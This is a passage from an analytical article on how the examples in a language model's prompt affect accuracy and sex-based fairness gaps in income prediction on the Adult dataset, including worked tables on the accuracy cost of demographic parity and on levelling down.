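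This would also explain why most of the improvement comes with the balanced prompt. Half of the women in that prompt are already high earners. Replacing the four men with women adds more women but keeps the same proportion of high earners among them, so the further effect should be smaller, as is the average narrowing of 0.011.

The sex-swapping results support part of this account. With either set of records, the model selected eight more women when the records were labelled "female" than when they were labelled "male". But it selected 39 women with no examples and 84 with the women's records relabelled as men, so most of the increase did not depend on the label "female". The relabelled records may still have included the word "Wife", which would have helped the model match them to women. If they didn't, the model must have relied mainly on similarities in work and education.

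When Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence in a small model's prompt with another of the same class and length, the answer hardly changed. Only the class seemed to matter. Sex is not the class in an income prompt, so changing it should have little effect unless the model uses sex to predict someone's class. That is plausible, since the model selects women much less often than men when it has no examples, but nobody has traced it inside a model making income predictions.

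### Do any examples help?

Perhaps the examples correct how often the model predicts a high income. With no examples, GPT-3.5-turbo predicted a high income for 135 people, when 256 were high earners. A prompt in which half the people are high earners might pull the rate of high-income predictions for both sexes towards 50%, and the rate further from 50% would move more.

Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, describe the output of a prompted model in roughly this way. They studied models that write invented records of people, using 20 to 100 examples, and found that links between group and outcome in the examples carried over into the new records. As a rough framework, they treat the output as a weighted average:

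output ≈ (1 − α) × the model's output without examples + α × the pattern in the examples

They do not estimate α, but the formula can be applied to selection rates. With no examples, GPT-3.5-turbo selected 15% of the women and 37.5% of the men. If α were 0.4 and the examples implied a 50% rate for everyone, the rates would rise to 29% and 42.5%. The gap would narrow from 0.223 to 0.134 even if the sex of the people in the examples had no effect.

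In the actual results, with the women's records relabelled as men, the model selected 45 more women and 46 more men than it had with no examples, so the gap did not narrow. The parity ratio did improve, from 0.41 to 0.59, because both selection rates rose. With the unchanged men's records, the model selected 15 more women and 10 more men. A general correction therefore explains why accuracy improved on this balanced test set, but little of the narrower gap.

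In the sex-swapping experiment, women-only prompts did not appear to narrow the gap by making the model less accurate for men. With no examples, the model was right about 188 of the 256 men, compared with 189 when the prompt included eight women and 190 when it included eight men. Across all seven prompts, the number of correct predictions ranged from 163 to 200 for women but only from 187 to 191 for men, although the examples did change which men the model got wrong.

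### How much accuracy parity has to cost

Some losses of accuracy are unavoidable because the measure of fairness requires mistakes. Demographic parity does whenever the groups' base rates differ. Take 1,000 people in Adult's proportions, with women making up a third of them, and a model that predicts every income correctly. It selects 38 of the 333 women and 208 of the 667 men. To reach exact parity, it has to start making mistakes:

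| Predictions | Women selected | Men selected | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 38 | 208 | 0 |
| Women's rate raised to men's | 104 | 208 | 66 |
| Same total, shared equally | 82 | 164 | 88 |
| Men's rate lowered to women's | 38 | 76 | 132 |

The cheapest way to reach parity is to give the favourable answer to 66 low-earning women, which costs about seven percentage points of accuracy. In general, the smallest possible loss is

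share of the smaller group × difference in base rates = 0.333 × 0.198 = 0.066

Lowering men's rate by one percentage point causes twice as many errors as raising women's rate by one point, because there are twice as many men. Raising only women's rate would therefore close the gap with the fewest errors, but a lender that can make only 246 loans can't do that. It would have to refuse 44 high-earning men and accept 44 low-earning women instead.

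*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. All three ways to reach parity in the table give error rates that add up to exactly this minimum. Raising women's rate, for example, gives an error rate of 0.198 for women and zero for men.

On a balanced test set, a perfect model already has equal selection rates across groups, so achieving equal rates doesn't require any loss of accuracy. None of the accuracy differences that Hu and colleagues measured were therefore necessary to equalize selection rates.

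How much accuracy is lost also depends on the fairness measure. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that equalized odds does not rule out a perfect classifier, even when base rates differ. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that enforcing parity tends to reduce accuracy, while equalizing error rates often reduces it little or not at all.

Asking for both is much more expensive. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower limit on the mistakes of any model whose true and false positive rates are the same for both groups. When fewer than half of all people are high earners, it is

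error ≥ share of high earners × (1 − parity gap ÷ difference in base rates)

In the population of 1,000, 24.6% are high earners. A model with equal error rates and a parity gap of 0.10 must be wrong about at least 12% of people. If the gap is zero, it must be wrong about at least 24.6%, which is no better than calling everyone a low earner. A user who wants equal error rates on Adult should therefore expect a parity gap, and should be suspicious of a prompt that seems to remove both the parity gap and the difference in error rates.

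### Losses that better examples could avoid

An imperfect model can often narrow the gap and become more accurate at the same time. With the eight unchanged women as examples, GPT-3.5-turbo selected 37 more men than women and missed 49 high-earning women. Selecting 37 of those women would have closed the gap and raised accuracy from 74.8% to 82.0%. Selecting 37 more low-earning women instead would also have closed the gap, but accuracy would have fallen to 67.6%. Because the parity gap is the same in both cases, it can't be used to tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

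When the men in the examples were changed to women, half of the additional women selected were high earners. These extra selections don't affect accuracy on a balanced test set, but they would lower it in Adult's natural proportions, where low-earning women outnumber high-earning ones about eight to one. If the error rates stayed the same, changing the examples would reduce accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on natural data instead of 0.6.

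The same calculation casts doubt on the broader claim that examples don't reduce accuracy. On the balanced test set, adding the eight examples of women raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.8%. At Adult's base rates, it would have lowered accuracy from about 82% to 78%, because the model predicted high income more often and most people in that population are low earners. This result comes from one model and one draw of examples. With GPT-4o-mini, which Li and colleagues did test on natural data, the women-only prompt with a label share of 0.5 was about as accurate as the zero-shot prompt.

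Accuracy and fairness usually improved together or worsened together across the prompts that Li and colleagues compared. The ten cases counted earlier cover GPT-4o-mini on all six tasks and four newer models on the Adult race task. Switching from the balanced prompt to the minority-only prompt with the same label share changed the gap in nine of them, and accuracy and fairness moved in the same direction in seven of those nine. The gap narrowed in five cases, and accuracy rose in three of them. The gap widened in four cases, and accuracy fell in all four. A poor set of examples can evidently harm both accuracy and fairness, and these prompts are far enough from the best achievable results that a user need not give up one to improve the other.

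Accuracy fell in seven of the ten cases, by between 0.3 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash on race) and 8.3 points (GPT-4o-mini on the credit data). In the GPT-4o-mini case, replacing the eight majority examples with eight more minority ones did not change the gap between the sexes.

### Raising women's rate or lowering men's

A narrower gap may mean that more women get the favourable answer or that fewer men do, and those who care about equality may feel very differently about the two. Two changes to the prompt of eight men show the contrast. Both brought the gap down from 0.203 to about 0.16 or 0.17:

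| Change to the men's examples | Women selected | Men selected | Parity gap | Parity ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 106 | 0.203 | 0.51 | 0.715 |
| All relabelled as women | 62 | 105 | 0.168 | 0.59 | 0.709 |
| All given the same income label (r_y = 0) | 31 | 72 | 0.160 | 0.43 | 0.654 |

Relabelling the men as women narrowed the gap almost entirely because the model selected more women. Changing the income labels narrowed it slightly more, but because the model selected fewer people of both sexes, a result often called levelling down. The model correctly identified only 31 high-earning women, down from 51. Men lost 34 favourable answers and women lost 23, so the gap shrank even though women were worse off too. A user who looked only at the gap would choose this prompt, but the parity ratio gives the opposite ranking because women lost a larger proportion of their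 favourable answers.

Lowering men's rate is not always levelling down in this objectionable sense. With the women's examples, the model selected 13 fewer men when their records were labelled "female" than when they were labelled "male". Six of the 13 were low earners whom the model would have selected by mistake, so rejecting them took away nothing they had a claim to. The other seven were high earners, who lost a favourable answer they deserved.

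Conventional methods can also mix the two. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, one method trains a classifier alongside a second model, the adversary, to make the classifier's predictions less dependent on sex. On Adult, it reduced the parity gap from 0.181 to 0.048, while accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.1%. The averages imply that women's selection rate rose from roughly 8% to 14%, while men's fell from about 26% to 19%. The classifiers also found a smaller share of all high earners, down from about 61% to 54%, and the equal opportunity gap more than doubled, from 0.096 to 0.218.
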